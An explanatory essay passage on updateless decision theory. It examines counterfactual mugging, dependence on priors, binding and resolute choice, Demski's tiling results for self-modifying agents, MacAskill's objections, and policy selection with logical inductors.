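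A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that policy selection follows from a standard result in decision theory. Leonard Savage defined an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and proved that someone whose preferences among acts meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. A policy is an act in this sense, since it determines what the agent gets after heads and after tails. So an agent with consistent preferences among policies will choose the one with the highest expected utility.

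This is a good reason to think that policy selection needs no special machinery. But it does not show that an agent that has seen tails should still care how policies compare across both states. The theorem also does not determine which probabilities the agent should have, since it derives them from the agent's own preferences.

Some readers of Nesov's post tested the method with higher stakes. In one comment, Omega would have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed the other way, but now wants the agent to murder 15 people. One reader said he would do it if Omega was trustworthy. Another replied that anyone who seems to receive such a request is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. A third called this a dodge and asked what the agent should do if it is sane. As the reply about insanity suggests, the agent must account for the chance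 that the offer is not what it appears to be. But if that chance is small enough and the prize large enough, policy selection recommends the murders, unless the agent's utilities rule them out.

### How much depends on the prior

Let q be the prior probability of heads. Paying is the better policy if

10,000 · q − 100 · (1 − q) > 0

which is true when q is greater than 1/101, or about 0.99%. More generally, if the price is c and the prize is R, q must exceed c/(c + R). At a q of 10%, paying is worth $910 on average. At 1% it is worth $1, and at 0.5% it loses $49.50.

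Omega doesn't need to be very accurate. If the coin is fair and Omega is equally likely to read a payer and a refuser correctly, paying is the better policy as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time. Fraud is a greater danger in practice, because a stranger who claims to be Omega might ask everyone for $100 and never reward anyone. If the coin is fair and the real Omega predicts perfectly, paying remains the better policy until the chance of fraud reaches about 98%. The chance is surely higher for actual strangers who tell this story, which may be part of why paying seems absurd. Nesov avoided the issue by stipulating that the agent knows Omega is honest.

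Two people can agree about everything they have seen and still disagree about paying, because their priors differ. Suppose that Omega uses an election instead of a coin. Before the election, Anna gave the eventual loser a 5% chance of winning, while Ben gave the same candidate 0.5%. After the defeat, Omega asks each of them for $100. If the candidate had won, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid after a defeat. A policy of paying is worth $405 by Anna's prior and −$49.50 by Ben's, so if they both select policies, Anna pays and Ben refuses.

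Anna and Ben disagree about how likely the other election result was, and a defeat that both expected does little to settle that. More evidence can sometimes help. If Omega had used a coin, they could both have adopted a policy of paying only if a thousand test tosses showed the coin was roughly fair. They would then usually agree, provided neither had ruled out a fair coin in advance and Omega took the tests into account in its predictions. But this works only because they agree about what results to expect from fair and biased coins, and an election can't be rerun a thousand times to provide similar evidence. No prior makes an all-upside policy worse than the baseline, so Anna and Ben could not disagree in this way about such a policy.

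The prior also has to cover other beings that might reward or punish the agent for its policy. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who makes no request and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 · (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 · p. Paying is better if p is less than 99/299, or about 33%. (A commenter who worked through the problem got 9/29, about 31%, by setting the price at a tenth of the prize.)

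When Omega appears, the agent can see that it hasn't met No-mega. But an updateless agent still counts the worlds where No-mega came instead, so the observation doesn't change the comparison. Other commenters thought No-mega could be ignored in practice, because a being that rewards people who would pay is about as likely as one that rewards people who would refuse, and the two cancel out. This seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about the prior that is much harder to check than whether a coin is fair.

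*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post from July 2009, traced the probability of one half to the time before Omega announced the result. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so the figure describes what somebody knew at that time. A person who had measured the coin's speed and spin as it left Omega's hand could have been nearly certain of tails, and would then have expected paying to lose almost $100. The agent therefore has to decide how much information its prior should include. This decision is harder if Omega bets on a mathematical fact, which the agent could in principle have worked out beforehand.

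Demski discusses this dependence in his 2026 essay *coherent care*. He treats a decision problem as a test that presents a decision method with one or more situations, takes the actions the method recommends, and returns a utility. He concludes that accepting the mugging is better if methods are judged by their average results. But the test provides only the agent's beliefs in each situation, so the agent must supply its own prior. He calls this "a real cost of UDT". An evidential agent needs only the beliefs and preferences it has when it acts, and a causal agent also needs information about causes. Having to supply a prior is a small drawback for agents that have one built in, as many theoretical models of agents do.

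The essay also allows that an agent might refuse to pay because it wants utility in the real world rather than in some other possible one. How the coin lands is then part of what the agent cares about. Demski says he has not fully worked out this idea. If it is right, two agents with the same prior could also disagree about paying because they care to different degrees about worlds that turn out not to be real.

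### Many coins, or one coin used twice

A commenter on Nesov's post said that paying would seem much less strange if the game were repeated. Suppose the agent faces ten muggings, each with its own fair coin. If it always pays and k of the coins land heads, it ends up with 10,100 · k − 1,000 dollars.

| Heads in ten tosses | Probability | Total for an agent that always pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 | −$1,000 |
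| 1 | 10 in 1,024 | $9,100 |
| 2 | 45 in 1,024 | $19,200 |
| 5 | 252 in 1,024 | $49,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | $100,000 |

An agent that never pays ends with nothing, so the agent that always pays does worse only if all ten coins land tails. Strictly speaking, the case is still mixed-upside, because this state has a positive probability for any finite number of independent tosses. But a single mugging leaves the payer worse off half the time, while ten muggings do so less than 0.1% of the time.

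Repetition helps less when heads is unlikely. With Anna's 5% chance of heads, ten muggings are worth $4,050 on average, but the chance that all ten land tails is nearly 60%. She would need 90 muggings to bring the chance of a loss below 1%. One head would cover the other 89 payments and leave her $1,100 ahead. With Ben's 0.5% chance, each additional mugging loses another $49.50 on average.

Repetition also doesn't help the self who faces the last request after nine tails. That self has already paid $900 and knows it can't win any of it back. Under the prior, its payment is worthwhile because of the equally likely world in which nine tails are followed by a head. This self is in the same position as the one in Nesov's original problem, except that it has $900 less.

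When muggings are repeated, updateful agents may find the earlier payments easier to justify. If Omega predicts an agent's behaviour from its record, even a causal agent has reason to pay now so that Omega will expect it to pay later. That reason disappears at the last mugging, so such an agent will refuse then if it knows which mugging is last. If Omega can foresee this refusal whatever the record shows, the agent also gains nothing by paying at the mugging before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier mugging, back to the first. Policy selection avoids this result because it gives the agent a reason to pay at the last mugging too.

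The coins must also be independent. In Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Omega returns a week later with a second request based on the same toss, so the self who lost the first time has to pay again.

A single coin can nevertheless benefit both selves if Omega uses it for two opposite bets. In the first, the agent pays after tails and collects after heads. In the second, it pays after heads and collects after tails. An agent that always pays gets:

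| | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Second bet | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Both bets together | $9,900 | $9,900 |

These are the payoffs of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, so an agent that takes both bets does better in every outcome than one that never pays, although each bet alone loses money in one outcome.

Combining the bets also removes the dependence on the prior. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5% expects to lose $49.50 on the first bet and gain $9,949.50 on the second, for a total of $9,900, which is the same for any other probability. This person would rather take only the second bet, so everyone will agree to the package only if the bets can't be taken separately. Whether a set of exchanges is all-upside depends on the total in each state. Ten muggings with separate coins fail this test only because they lose money overall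 if all ten coins land tails.

### When Omega's probabilities differ from the agent's

Omega may have its own probabilities for the outcomes. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one reader proposed that an agent should judge the bet by how Omega came to choose it. The discussion was about bets on mathematical statements, but the same issue arises with a coin or an election. If Omega had given the losing candidate an even chance, Ben's payment would be worth $4,950 by Omega's probabilities and −$49.50 by his own.

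Demski took the proposal to mean that the agent should adopt Omega's state of ignorance, and he objected that the agent would then accept bad deals. Suppose Omega asks for $10 and says it would have given the agent $1,000,000 in a different world, which the agent had always considered extremely improbable. If that world had one chance in ten million, a policy of paying would lose about $9.90 on average. Demski saw no reason for the agent to pay, even if Omega sincerely thought the other world was likely.

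He based his answer on *reflective consistency*. A decision method is reflectively consistent if an agent that used it to choose a decision method would choose that same method. An agent that selects policies by its own prior already acts as it would have wanted to beforehand, so it has no reason to switch methods. If it used Omega's probabilities instead, it would sometimes choose policies under which it expected to lose, and would want to change how it made decisions.

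Demski then thought of a complication. Omega might make its prediction by simulating a copy of the agent with an altered prior, so that the copy considered the improbable world likely. The agent's reward in that world would depend on the copy's choice. Demski first called this unfair, since no method can be expected to do well if Omega can rewrite the agent's mind at will. He contrasted it with a case where Omega shows the copy evidence that the agent already expects it might see. If the agent regretted the copy's choice in that case, the fault would lie in the agent's own method.

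He went on to suggest that the agent and its altered copy might cooperate, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The copy's choice determines whether the agent gets the $1,000,000, and the copy believes the agent's choice does the same for it. Each might therefore pay, expecting the other to do the same. But even then, the agent would be giving up $10 in a world it considers likely for a reward in one it considers very unlikely, which is a bad bet by its own prior. Demski concluded that an Omega offering these terms was "a cheapskate not worth dealing with".

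The other commenter came to agree that the agent should probably refuse such bets, but pointed out that Omega's beliefs still matter because they can affect which bets it offers. If Omega searches for false statements to bet on, the agent should refuse even when it can't tell whether a given statement is true. Similarly, Omega might toss ten fair coins, look for one that landed tails, and offer a bet on that toss. Omega would never have chosen a toss that landed heads, so no world in the agent's prior contains the $10,000 reward. The agent should use its own probabilities, but they should account for what Omega knew and how it picked the bet.

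Demski agreed that the method of selection could matter, and added that it could also favour paying. An agent that considers only the bet it receives should refuse one it can immediately see it will lose, such as a bet on a self-contradictory statement. But if Omega's procedure was equally likely to choose a true statement, paying may be part of a policy that does well on average over all the bets Omega might have offered.

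## Why should the self who pays go along with the policy?

By the time Omega asks for the $100, the agent knows that the coin landed tails and that it will get nothing back. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, which explains why an agent would want that policy but not why the self holding the money should carry it out. The usual answers appeal to something beyond what that self stands to gain, such as what the agent would have agreed to earlier, or what it cares about in the world where the coin landed heads.

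### Binding before the toss

Suppose the agent hears about the bet a day early, and a bank offers it a contract, which Omega will know about, that takes $100 from its account if the coin lands tails. Signing has an expected value of $4,950, so even a causal decision theorist signs. She uses causal decision theory to arrange a payment she would refuse under the same theory once the coin had landed tails, so the theory isn't reflectively consistent here. Policy selection is reflectively consistent in this case, because an agent that uses it will pay without a contract. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that causal decision theory isn't reflectively consistent in Newcomb's problem either.

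Hardly anyone disputes the value of signing the bank's contract. Schwarz, a critic of functional decision theory, calls it uncontroversial that an agent facing a version of Newcomb's problem should commit itself to one-boxing if it can do so in time. But he adds that such a commitment turns the future self into an automaton that executes a plan without deciding anything. Similarly, under the contract, the bank takes the money after tails without having to persuade the agent. An agent that never signed still has to decide, and even if signing would have been wise, that doesn't settle whether it should pay now.

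The self who is asked to pay is like a homeowner who should have bought flood insurance, didn't, and had no flood. She has no reason to send the premium now. A defender of paying can answer that Omega, unlike an ordinary insurer, covers everyone who would send the premium afterwards, whether or not they signed up. That difference explains why the policy of paying scores so well, but a homeowner whose house stayed dry still gains nothing by sending the premium.

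*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two senses of binding. In the first, the agent has extra options, each of which takes it straight to the outcome of some plan and skips the choices along the way. In the second, the agent has extra willpower, so it carries out whatever it plans. Meacham points out that willpower doesn't help an agent that sticks to standard decision theory, because the agent would carry out a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and carrying out one that conflicts with it means abandoning the theory. The contract binds in the first sense. An updateless agent that pays without a contract looks more like an agent with willpower, and an updateful theorist will say that it has stopped choosing rationally.

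Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne used the first sense to defend standard theory against cases where it leads to disaster. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one at a time at ever shorter intervals. If she takes infinitely many, she loses 10. Each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself, she could have taken a large finite number and ended up with almost 1. They blamed her inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. Meacham thinks we should reject the general claim, which he calls the Binding Principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

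If he is right, a causal theorist can't excuse her poor average against Omega by saying that nobody offered her a contract. But this doesn't yet give her a reason to pay. Eve has reason to regret her method by her own standards, because she herself ends up with −9, whereas a self who sees tails and refuses has $100 more than if it had paid.

For a causal theorist to sign the contract, it also has to come before Omega's prediction. Suppose that Omega made its prediction last week, from a brain scan, and will toss the coin tomorrow. She can no longer affect the prediction, so the contract only adds a 50% chance of losing $100, and she won't sign. (An evidential theorist might, because signing would be evidence of what the scan showed.) Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* works through a similar case, in which a researcher has copied an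 artificial agent's source code and may attack it with a virus. Paying him costs $100, and refusing means $150 of damage. A causal agent treats the probability of attack as a fixed p, so binding itself to refuse costs $150p on average, while leaving itself free to pay costs $100p. It therefore leaves itself free, however likely the attack.

Predictions made before the agent existed are harder still to deal with, because no earlier self could have agreed to the policy. Barnett says a policy begins with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. If a professor writes an exact algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it, both agents' policies begin at the whiteboard. If the professor only tells the students to build an agent that uses their favourite decision theory, each policy begins with a student's design. Barnett's rule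 therefore covers predictions made from the source code before it runs, but not predictions based on the programmer's habits. An updateless theory doesn't need a starting point for the policy, because it evaluates what would follow if the agent's method gave a certain output, wherever and whenever that output is computed. But then its case for paying can't rest on what an actual earlier self would have chosen.

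Updateful agents do not always want to become updateless. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, who meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without knowing which kind of agent they face. The updateless agents cooperate, since most of their partners reason as they do, and the causal agents defect against them and do better. A commenter replied that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your choices mirror theirs. This seems right, but it means that a causal agent in this population has no reason to switch. The argument from reflective consistency is strongest when the agent faces a predictor like Omega, who can tell the two kinds of agent apart.

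### Keeping to a plan that nobody made

In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it even when a later step looks harmful by itself, without a contract forcing it to. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, describes ordinary decisions similarly. When someone acts on a past decision, the decision has rational authority over her, but she stays in control, unlike Schwarz's automaton.

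Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can be resolute. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that she can. According to some, it can be rational not to reopen a decision. According to others, a person may rationally follow a way of deliberating that serves her well, even when it goes against her present preferences. Bermúdez (2010) is more doubtful, arguing that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but that the agent can't use it to guide her action from that perspective.

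Even if resolute choice is rational, it needs a plan, and Nesov's agent never made one because it first hears of the bet after the coin has landed. Cohesive decision theory, which Meacham sketches in a footnote, covers this case. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, sums it up as doing what you would have bound yourself to do, and considers it the closest academic relative of functional decision theory. It has causal and evidential versions, which differ in how the agent evaluates plans. Meacham used it mainly to show that, under some decision rules, agents who can't bind themselves avoid disaster.

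But the case for loyalty is weaker when the plan is hypothetical. Someone who breaks a resolution lets down an earlier self who was relying on it. Nesov's agent has no such earlier self. It would have agreed to pay, but people aren't usually bound by agreements they would have made. A woman who would have sold her house last year at a certain price doesn't have to sell at that price today.

Under Barnett's theory, the agent does not condition on anything it has observed since its policy began. Barnett therefore recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, but admits that he knows no compelling argument for paying in that case. He relies instead on Parfit's hitchhiker, where the same refusal to condition lets the agent make a promise that the driver believes.

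The hitchhiker who pays, however, is alive because of the policy, at least if the driver never errs. Someone can therefore pay the driver and refuse Omega. Barnett could answer that paying in both cases follows from one simple rule, and that anyone who wants an exception must say where it begins. One candidate is to follow the policy only if no possible self loses. But when predictors sometimes err, whether any self loses depends on how finely one divides the states, so the exception would have no sharp boundary.

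### When does an updateless agent trust itself?

Demski and colleagues prove theorems about reflective consistency. They ask whether updateless agents that can rewrite their own policies would want to. An agent at one moment *trusts* itself at another if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to modify that other self. A property *tiles* if the agent's earlier selves trust its later ones with respect to changes that could remove the property.

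The theorems would fail in a world that rewarded self-modification itself, or punished agents for being written in C++, so they need a fairness assumption. Demski and colleagues suppose that every self-modifying action has a harmless imitation that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that could take a soldering iron to its own circuits could instead pretend to. If the agent uses the imitation and writes the changed rows into its policy from the start, it behaves exactly as it would have after the real modification, without modifying anything. *Policy Fairness* is the assumption that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because an equally good policy without self-modification is always available.

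Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles everything in one calculation, so the agent at one moment never has to trust itself at another. They want a result that respects the *Vingean principle*, which requires a theory of trust to allow for agents that can't predict what their later selves will do. UDT 1.0 is more promising, since it chooses one row at a time while uncertain about the rest, but it can fall into coordination traps, as the numbered copies did. Their second theorem rules out these traps by assuming *Policy Coordination*, the condition that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. Given this and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They acknowledge that the result relies too heavily on Policy Coordination, which amounts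 to the agent believing that its decisions are good.

The third theorem has the agent reason about its own method. It needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes exactly one row, which isn't its own, and can't force a further self-modification |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Changing a row is worth the same as pretending to change it when the row already holds the new action |
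| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the agent leaves one of two rows to a calculation of the best pair of actions, it expects to do at least as well as with the best pair it can name |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best action for a row by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though not of what it will choose |

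The proof starts with any self-modifying action. Fairness implies that this action is worth the same as pretending while the other row already holds the new action. That value can't exceed the value of the best pair of actions for the two rows. The faith assumption implies that the agent does at least that well if it picks the first action and leaves the second to the calculation of the best pair. The last two assumptions imply that this calculation gives what the agent was going to do anyway, so some ordinary action is at least as good as the modification. A fourth theorem, in an appendix, has the same conclusion but uses different versions of the faith and coordination assumptions.

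Demski and colleagues call these results sketches and acknowledge their weaknesses. They compare the faith assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, which comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. The proof also requires probabilities that can refer to themselves, itself a difficult subject. They have only conjectures for agents with limited computing time. They expect a similar theorem to hold for some improved form of logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to define UDT for such agents did not produce such a theorem.

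The theorems calculate every expectation from the prior, even after the agent has seen tails, so by that measure the agent has no wish to change. A self that judged by what it now knows would spend up to $100 to delete the row that tells it to pay. The theorems therefore show, under strong assumptions, that an agent that is already updateless has no reason to stop being so, but they don't give other agents a reason to become updateless. Other methods can also be stable, since even an agent whose only rule is to leave everything as it is will keep that rule.

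### Caring about a world that did not happen

The self who sees tails may pay because it still cares about what happens in the heads world. In the formula for policy selection, P(w) and U(w, p) appear only as a product. An agent that gives heads a probability of 1/2 and values a dollar equally in both worlds therefore ranks policies exactly like one that gives heads a probability of 1/4 and values a dollar there three times as much. Nobody could tell from the agent's choices which part is belief and which is concern, so one can read the prior as a measure of how much the agent cares about each world. On this reading, the self who pays knows the coin landed tails and still gives the heads world the same weight as before.

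The self who pays doesn't have to care about both worlds equally. At Omega's prices, it will pay as long as a dollar after heads is worth more than 1% as much to it as a dollar after tails.

This makes paying as reasonable as any other sacrifice for something one values, but it gives a self without that concern no reason to pay. It also leaves open where the weights come from, a question Dai raises about puzzles in which an agent doesn't know which of several observers it is. Philosophers have proposed rival rules for assigning probabilities in these puzzles. UDT turns the rules into different preferences, and Dai asks whether that is right and where the preferences are supposed to come from.

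Dai also observes that *indexical* values, which refer to the agent's own position (such as "I want money for myself"), are not reflectively consistent. Suppose that a machine will copy you tonight, and that tomorrow one of the two resulting people can give up $10 so that the other gets $100. Today you have an even chance of becoming either, so you want the exchange to go ahead, for an average gain of $45. Tomorrow, the person with the $10 will still want money for himself, but "myself" will now refer only to him, so he will prefer to keep the $10.

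A coin toss can have the same effect. Before the toss, "my money" includes whatever the agent would get after heads and after tails, but once the coin lands tails, it includes only what the agent gets in that branch. A self who cares only about its own branch places no value on the $10,000 it would have received after heads.

UDT avoids the conflict by leaving out indexical values. U(w, p) scores a whole world, so the score cannot depend on which person in that world is asking. Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks when he describes this, because people do seem to have indexical values. A commenter replied that committing in advance to care about your copies always makes sense, so failing to do so is irrational. The commenter compared this failure to the impatience that makes people go back on their own plans, and thought that rational selves would negotiate a common view. The comparison is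 good, but the commitment makes sense before the copying, and the person who now has to give up $10 can still ask why he should act on it.

### Insurance behind a veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone choosing rules for a society impartially would choose as if she had an equal chance of being any of its members, and so would favour the rules with the highest average utility. In a footnote, Demski and colleagues describe UDT as this kind of utilitarian reasoning applied to an agent's possible selves, where one self gives up money because this increases total welfare. If the coin is fair, both selves count equally. For an agent that doesn't know which self it will be, the $100 is an insurance premium, paid after tails for cover that would have paid out after heads.

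Harsanyi's argument works better for one agent than for a society in one respect, because the two selves share a utility function and there is no need to compare the utilities of different people. But it is weaker in another, because nobody receives the $10,000 once the coin has landed tails, whereas a tax on the rich can benefit poor people who exist.

A veil of ignorance doesn't by itself favour paying, either. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people behind the veil should make the worst outcome as good as they can. The worst outcome of a policy of paying is losing $100, while the worst outcome of a policy of refusing is losing nothing, so his rule favours refusing. The veil supports paying only if we already accept that people behind it should maximise expected utility.

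Demski adds in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that the parties must all step behind the same veil. A single agent can reasonably assume that its possible selves share a prior, because they all started with it. Separate people can't assume this. They agree about a great deal only because they have long been learning about the same world, and behind a veil they lose what they learned, so they have no reason to expect their priors to match. Anna and Ben, who gave the losing candidate chances of 5% and 0.5%, would each step behind a veil and disagree about the same $100. Demski concludes that UDT agents can coordinate with themselves in this way but not with each other.

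### Judging a choice by probabilities one has given up

The philosopher William MacAskill rejects the standard that all these arguments share. Demski had told him that functional decision theory should do well when measured by expected utility under the problem's prior. MacAskill replied that this isn't a compelling way to compare decision theories. Suppose he used to think that he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. The avocado sandwich is the better choice by his prior, but he should obviously take the hummus.

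Demski answered that the policy with the highest score under the prior is to take whichever sandwich you turn out to like. "I like avocado" and "I like hummus" are different observations with separate rows in the policy, so an updateless agent that learns it likes hummus also eats the hummus. Demski is right about this example, where policy selection and updating lead to the same choice, as they did with the umbrella.

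MacAskill's objection doesn't depend on sandwiches. In his case *Bomb*, as Schmied retells it, the last person alive must take one of two boxes prepared by a long-dead predictor. She sees a bomb in the left box, and taking that box will burn her to death. The right box holds a glitter bomb, which will take hours to clean up. The predictor put the bomb in the left box only if it expected her to take the right box if she saw the bomb, and it errs once in a trillion trillion times.

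A policy of taking the left box avoids the cleaning unless the predictor errs. If the cleaning is as bad as losing $100, this policy does best under the prior unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. An agent that selects policies and values its life at less than that will take the left box and burn. It dies to save other possible selves some cleaning, though it can see that their situation is not the real one. The prior was not mistaken, but the agent has since learned more, and MacAskill denies that probabilities it has abandoned should outweigh what it now knows. Pointing out that the policy scored best under the prior doesn't answer him, because he rejects that standard.

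### One question or two?

The two sides could agree that they are answering different questions. Updateful theories evaluate which act is best now, while UDT evaluates which policy is best, so "refuse" can be the right answer to the first question and "pay" the right answer to the second. In *coherent care*, Demski attributes this view to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations with him. Demski finds something similar in MacAskill's critique, and in a proposal by the researcher Cole Wyeth to treat action theory, policy theory and agent theory as separate fields. MacAskill's *global* version of causal decision theory evaluates acts, rules and dispositions alike by what they cause. Schmied objects that it still can't recommend paying if the coin is deterministic, because an agent that has learned the result ignores the heads world whichever of these it is evaluating.

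The self who has seen tails then has two correct evaluations but must still make a single decision. Herrmann could reply that "What should I do now?" is a question about acts. But then the updateful answer would determine every actual decision, and a defender of UDT would have little reason to accept this way of reconciling the two evaluations.

Demski argues against it in two ways. He first asks what it takes to put an agent into a decision problem. In the *smoking lesion* problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion that causes cancer also makes people more likely to smoke. A causal theorist smokes, and if she knows this about herself, she can't believe that the statistics apply to her, so nobody can put her into the problem as described. To find this fault, one has to run her whole method through the problem and check whether the beliefs it was given match what happens, because a description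 of her beliefs and options at the moment of choice doesn't reveal it. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a method if they match, and he thinks it is usually unfair to criticise a method for its results in a problem that isn't calibrated for it.

Demski considers two versions of the requirement, and they favour opposite sides. The looser one allows Omega to ask what the agent would do after tails even when the coin has landed heads. Counterfactual mugging is then a fair test, and agents that pay do better on average. The stricter one forbids Omega to fool even an imagined agent, so an agent that hears "tails" must allow that it may exist only in Omega's prediction and that the real coin has landed heads. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, paying is worth $4,950 on average to the real agent, so an updateful agent that cares about the real one will also pay. Demski leans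 towards the looser version because it admits more problems, though he can imagine concluding that the two are equally general. His argument also judges methods by their average results, a standard MacAskill would not accept.

Demski's other argument concerns what makes something a single agent. The parts of an agent mostly serve shared purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through the water. He thinks an agent's decisions should serve shared purposes too, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. Updateful advice can do so. An agent following it would spend up to $4,950 before the toss on a lock that will force it to pay, then up to $100 after tails on the key to avoid paying.

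Demski suggests that an agent is in conflict with itself if there is another way of deciding that it would prefer at every point where it makes a decision. Refusing in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma fails this test, since the heads self and the tails self would both prefer that both pay. Refusing passes in Nesov's problem, where one self pays for the other, because the agent decides only once, after tails, and at that point it prefers to refuse. This is consistent with Demski's concession that an agent may refuse if it wants utility only in the real world.

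### Keeping faith with a past self

Schmied (2026) gives up the claim that paying is the rational act. He suggests treating updateless choice as loyalty to one's past self. The agent makes one "great commitment", as early as it can, to act in whatever ways it would have been good to have committed itself to. Schmied leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory, and uses the name *commitment theory* for the study of how people should make their future selves act irrationally. He says that this gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory. He thinks that people are capable of such loyalty, much as someone can get up early because she told herself to the night before.

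He offers the view as common ground for philosophers who find the usual presentation absurd, but he doesn't hold it himself, because he thinks nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions in the end. Dai objected that it concedes too much, and would rather keep looking for an account of rationality on which people should always do what is rational. He worried that a second standard would leave the concepts more confused.

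Schmied's agent in front of the bomb keeps her commitment and dies. One reader wrote a different ending, in which she decides that her commitment can't have been as firm as she thought, and takes the right box. The arithmetic supports her doubt, because even if she had been 99.9% sure that she would take the left box, seeing the bomb should reduce her confidence to about one in a billion trillion. But it doesn't follow from this low probability that she should break her commitment.

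Loyalty is a reason to pay only for someone who committed before the coin landed. Someone who first hears of the idea while Omega is waiting for the money can still follow Schmied's advice to commit as soon as possible, but she can exempt the bet already in progress. The exemption saves her $100 and costs her nothing in any bet whose terms and prediction are still to come.

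## How much should the agent work out before fixing its policy?

Schmied advises making the great commitment as early as possible. But an agent that commits early has worked out very little and may commit to something foolish. This problem doesn't appear in the formula for policy selection, which takes the probabilities and utilities as given. A real agent has to calculate them, and the results can remove its reason to keep a bargain, just as seeing how a coin landed can.

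Suppose that Omega offers its usual bet on the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of 1/2 each, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. If the agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd, paying looks like a loss of $100, even though the agent has received no new information from outside. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski concludes that "thinking longer is a kind of updating", which is a problem for a theory in which agents are not supposed to update.

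Standard probability theory assumes a perfect reasoner, who is certain of the digit from the start because it follows from the definition of pi. Such a reasoner never has a prior under which paying looks good. Only an agent with *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows, has any reason to take the bargain. This agent has no single prior because its probabilities change with every step of calculation, so it has to decide at which step to choose its policy.

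A proposal called UDT 2 has the agent represent policies as programs and decide for itself how long to think before choosing one. Nobody has defined it precisely. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski described a similar scheme that he could define, in which the agent thinks for a short, fixed time before choosing. When the researcher Paul Christiano asked how this scheme differed from UDT 2, Demski replied that his was only "mostly updateless", with one adjustable setting for how much the agent works out before it chooses.

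### Choosing a program early and running it later

The scheme relies on a logical inductor, which works like a betting market in mathematical statements. Simple programs trade shares that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the price of a share serves as the statement's probability. A theorem prover settles more and more statements over time. The inductor sets prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Prices therefore come to reflect any pattern that such traders can find, often long before a proof is found. But this guarantee is about the long run and implies almost nothing about prices after a few stages.

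The agent faces a series of separate problems, numbered n, and has more time to think when n is larger. In problem n it does the following:

1. It runs the inductor for f(n) stages, where f(n) is much smaller than n. Demski's example is log n. For problem 2,000,000, a base-2 logarithm rounded down gives 20 stages.
2. It uses the prices at that stage to score a set of candidate programs. Each program takes a later set of prices as its input and returns an action.
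3. It selects the program with the highest score, except that it occasionally selects one at random.
4. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the resulting prices to the selected program, and takes the action that the program returns.

These programs are policies, and the later prices play the part of the observation. If m stands for f(n), the score of a program p is

E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]

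This is the utility the agent expects at stage m, given that it selects p. The formula refers to a problem x instead of problem n because a market that has run for 20 stages may not yet trade statements long enough to mention the number 2,000,000. The agent therefore scores p for a typical problem among those that allow 20 stages of early thinking, which are the problems from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. This loses little, because the program can take the details of problem n into account later.

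One of the available programs takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the later prices, so the agent can still fall back on updating.

The random selections, which Demski calls exploration, correct bad beliefs that the agent would otherwise never test. In the *5-and-10 problem*, an agent can take $5 or $10. If it believes that taking the $10 would lose it money, it always takes the $5 and never discovers its mistake. Random selection makes it try the $10 eventually, and traders who bet on a loss go broke. The early market must not be able to predict when the agent will explore, so Demski ties exploration to statements whose truth the market can't predict. For example, a statement might be true exactly when the market prices it below 1%. Traders can profit by buying it below that price and selling it above, so the price stays near 1% and such statements come true about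 1% of the time.

The agent should also explore early, and among programs rather than actions. If an agent in Newcomb's problem tried out actions at the last moment, when the predictor could no longer respond, it would find that taking both boxes always brought an extra $1,000. If it tries out programs early instead, a predictor can see which program it has selected and fill box B accordingly, so the agent learns how predictors respond to policies.

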